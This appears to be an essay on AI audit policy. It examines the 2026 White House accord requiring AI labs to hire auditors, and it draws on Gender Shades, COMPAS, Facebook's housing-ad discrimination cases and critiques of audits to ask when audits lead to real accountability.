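Leading AI executives signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 that contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). By 31 December each is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

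The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the internal standards that an auditor might check. An auditor could use the month to help write those standards, but would then be judging its own work.

Stan's list of the commitments does not specify who receives the auditor's report, whether anyone outside the company will see it, or what the company must do if it is critical. The board committee is the most likely reader. Its members could respond to a critical report by delaying a release or replacing a manager, but they could also take no action, and the public might never learn that the report was critical.

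A company that breaks a voluntary promise can still face legal consequences if it made the promise to the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may treat a false public assurance as deception, as it did with Facebook's privacy promises in 2011. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FTC subpoenaed two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, in October for documents on recent security incidents. It also reports that the FTC's chairman is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. He therefore knows what they promised, but a case against one of them would embarrass his own task force.

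Meta has meanwhile agreed to another audit as part of a legal settlement. In August it settled claims by 52 attorneys general that its platforms harmed children. It admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, change its platforms for teenagers and accept an independent auditor of its compliance (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If this auditor finds that Meta has ignored a limit on teenagers' night-time use, the attorneys general will have evidence that it broke a specific agreement and could presumably go back to court. Nobody outside Meta has a comparable agreement to enforce if the auditor hired under the accord finds something equally bad.

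### What an injured person can do with the result

None of the three arrangements lets an injured person sue a developer for failing its audit. Civil penalties normally go to the government. A victim has to rely on older law, such as negligence, product liability or the rules against discrimination, and can use the audit only as evidence.

A plaintiff in a negligence case often has to show that the company knew or should have known about a danger. A published audit report that warned of the same fault a year earlier would help considerably to show this. If the important passage is blacked out, the plaintiff's lawyer can ask a court to order the developer to hand over the full version. Rules on keeping records matter because a developer that could destroy the report after a year would often have done so before the victim found a lawyer.

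However, an audit helps only if it covers the harm in question. Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act mainly address catastrophic risk, so their auditors would have little reason to examine how a model treats a loan applicant. Audits of hiring tools can also be too narrow. Derek Mobley, a job applicant over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminated against him by age, race and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. A New York City bias audit of the same tools would not have helped with that claim, since those audits don't cover age.

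A company can also use a favourable audit to defend itself, even if the auditor never examined the fault that injured the plaintiff.

Courts can sometimes do more than award money. Lau and colleagues' September roundup mentions that Florida was seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A state can pay for a case like this, but an individual who has lost a job or a loan usually can't, and may not know that an audit exists.

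### What made companies fix their face-analysis software

The best-known evidence that an audit can change behaviour comes from Gender Shades, which had no legal force. In May 2017 Gender Shades tested three companies' software on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and measured how often it got the person's gender wrong. The researchers sent the companies the results before publishing them in early 2018, a practice borrowed from computer security, where researchers warn a company about a flaw before announcing it.

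*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos, that the original audit had not named.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
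| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the original audit had released new versions of their systems, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The two companies that the audit had not named were still making errors about as often as the named ones had in 2017. This fits the idea that publicly naming a company pushes it to act.

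These results don't prove that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. Companies that were already working on the problem might have released better software anyway. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so a company that knew the test could have focused on doing well on it. Still, IBM, Microsoft and Face++ all improved most for the group that the audit had shown they served worst, which would be unlikely if the audit had no influence.

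This finding was easy to act on for several reasons. It concerned a named product and a number that anyone with the photographs could check. The companies could reduce the errors by retraining their software, without giving up a line of business. The same table included rivals' scores, so a customer could switch. A redacted report on whether one developer's safeguards are adequate has almost none of these advantages, so its readers will have more trouble putting pressure on the company.

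### Why a famous audit may change little

Publicizing an audit's findings often fails to change how a system is used. ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS scores, which are used to predict reoffending, is one of the most famous algorithmic audits. Weeks later, in *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to continue considering the scores at sentencing, as long as they received written warnings, including one that studies had raised questions about whether the scores overstated the risk for minority offenders. The company that sold COMPAS disputed ProPublica's analysis, and the courts that bought COMPAS would not lose money by keeping it.

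Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. They linked the difference to an audit's design, its methods and the institutions around it. In Australia, for example, the regulator that inspected Trivago's algorithms could also take the company to court, and in 2022 a judge ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million.

An outside auditor can get a similar result if others act on the finding, but it may take years. In October 2016 ProPublica bought a housing advertisement on Facebook and found that it could hide the advertisement from Black, Hispanic and Asian American users. Facebook promised to fix this. A year later the reporters tried again, and Facebook approved dozens of rental advertisements that excluded protected groups. In 2019 the company settled lawsuits by civil-rights organisations and removed many of these options for advertisements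 about housing, jobs and credit. Academic researchers then showed that Facebook's software could still deliver such advertisements unevenly by race and sex, even when the advertiser had excluded nobody.

The Justice Department sued over this and settled in 2022 with the company, by then called Meta. The penalty was only $115,054, the legal maximum, but the other terms were more important. Meta had to build a system to reduce differences, by sex and estimated race, between the audience eligible to see a housing advertisement and the audience that saw it. In January 2023 the department announced numerical targets. By the end of that year, the difference could be no more than 10% for about 92% of the larger advertisements when compared by sex, and for 81% when compared by estimated race. An independent reviewer checked Meta's figures, and a court could enforce the agreement.

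More than six years passed between the first finding and those targets. Reporters had to repeat their test, researchers had to find the deeper fault, and private groups and the government had to sue under a housing law from 1968. That law was essential because it gave the government a clear violation to allege, whereas an auditor's finding that a model's safeguards are inadequate does not provide one.

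### The institutions around an audit

Raji and colleagues made a similar argument in *Outsider Oversight*, concluding that the turn towards "audits alone is unlikely to achieve actual algorithmic accountability". They wanted a national incident reporting system so that auditors would know where to look, a body to vet auditors and help them get access, and rules requiring audited companies to disclose the findings and respond to them.

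What happens after an audit can matter more than the auditor's skill, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an auditor has an 80% chance of finding a particular fault, the regulator has a 50% chance of receiving the finding in usable form and a 50% chance of then acting on it, and the company has a 70% chance of fixing the fault once the regulator acts. An existing fault then has a 14% chance of being fixed (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7). An auditor who finds 95% of faults would raise that to only 17%, while a rule that got every finding to the regulator in usable form would raise it to 28% with the original auditor.

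In practice the stages are not independent, since a regulator is more likely to act on a convincing report, and there would be no report to send without the auditor. But the calculation helps to explain why New York City got so little from its hiring audits while its complaints line was misdirecting callers. It also suggests that Illinois could get more from its audits at little expense by sending the Attorney General the unredacted report.

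A critic could answer that Gender Shades had no such institutions behind it. The three companies it audited were embarrassed, could fix the fault easily, and had close competitors. Publication may be enough where a fault is cheap to fix and easy for customers to see. Safeguards against rare catastrophes, by contrast, can be expensive and may delay a release, and customers can't tell whether they work.

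### Whether audits crowd out direct rules

In *Algorithmic Accountability*, the AI Now Institute, a research group generally critical of the technology industry, raises the more basic objection that audits can strengthen the industry's power and draw attention away from more structural responses, such as banning a use of AI altogether or limiting what data companies may collect. An audit tests how well a system works, so everyone involved tends to assume that the company may keep using it once the faults are fixed. The largest companies can also afford the most auditors and help define what an audit is.

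Face recognition illustrates the institute's concern. *Actionable Auditing* records a real improvement, but software that recognises darker-skinned faces more accurately can also make police surveillance of Black neighbourhoods more effective. A lower error rate does not address objections to the surveillance itself. The error rates in the table could not have settled whether IBM should stop selling general-purpose face recognition or Amazon should suspend police use of its software, as both did in June 2020 during the protests over George Floyd's murder.

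Events in 2026 also give the objection some support. The accord's promise to hire auditors came in the same month that binding safeguards stalled in the Senate, although this doesn't show that one caused the other. The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules directly by barring states from adding their own duties on the subjects it covers. If its regulations on corrective action were weak, Americans could end up with more audits and fewer enforceable duties than they would have without it.

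Defenders of audits reply that audits are a good way to get the facts that direct rules need. When Boston banned its agencies from using face recognition in 2020, supporters of the ban pointed to the software's errors on darker-skinned faces. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. According to the commission, Rite Aid had failed to check the system's accuracy, and its staff had followed or searched innocent shoppers after false matches, which were more common in mainly Black and Asian areas. The commission needed evidence of how the system performed to justify the ban.

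The reply is convincing for harms that depend on how a system performs, but weaker when people already know enough to decide without an audit. Since February 2025, the EU has prohibited employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers could ban this without auditing every such product because much of the objection would remain even if the software read emotions perfectly. But to find out which employers are using it, the authorities still need inspectors who can look inside a company and report what they find.
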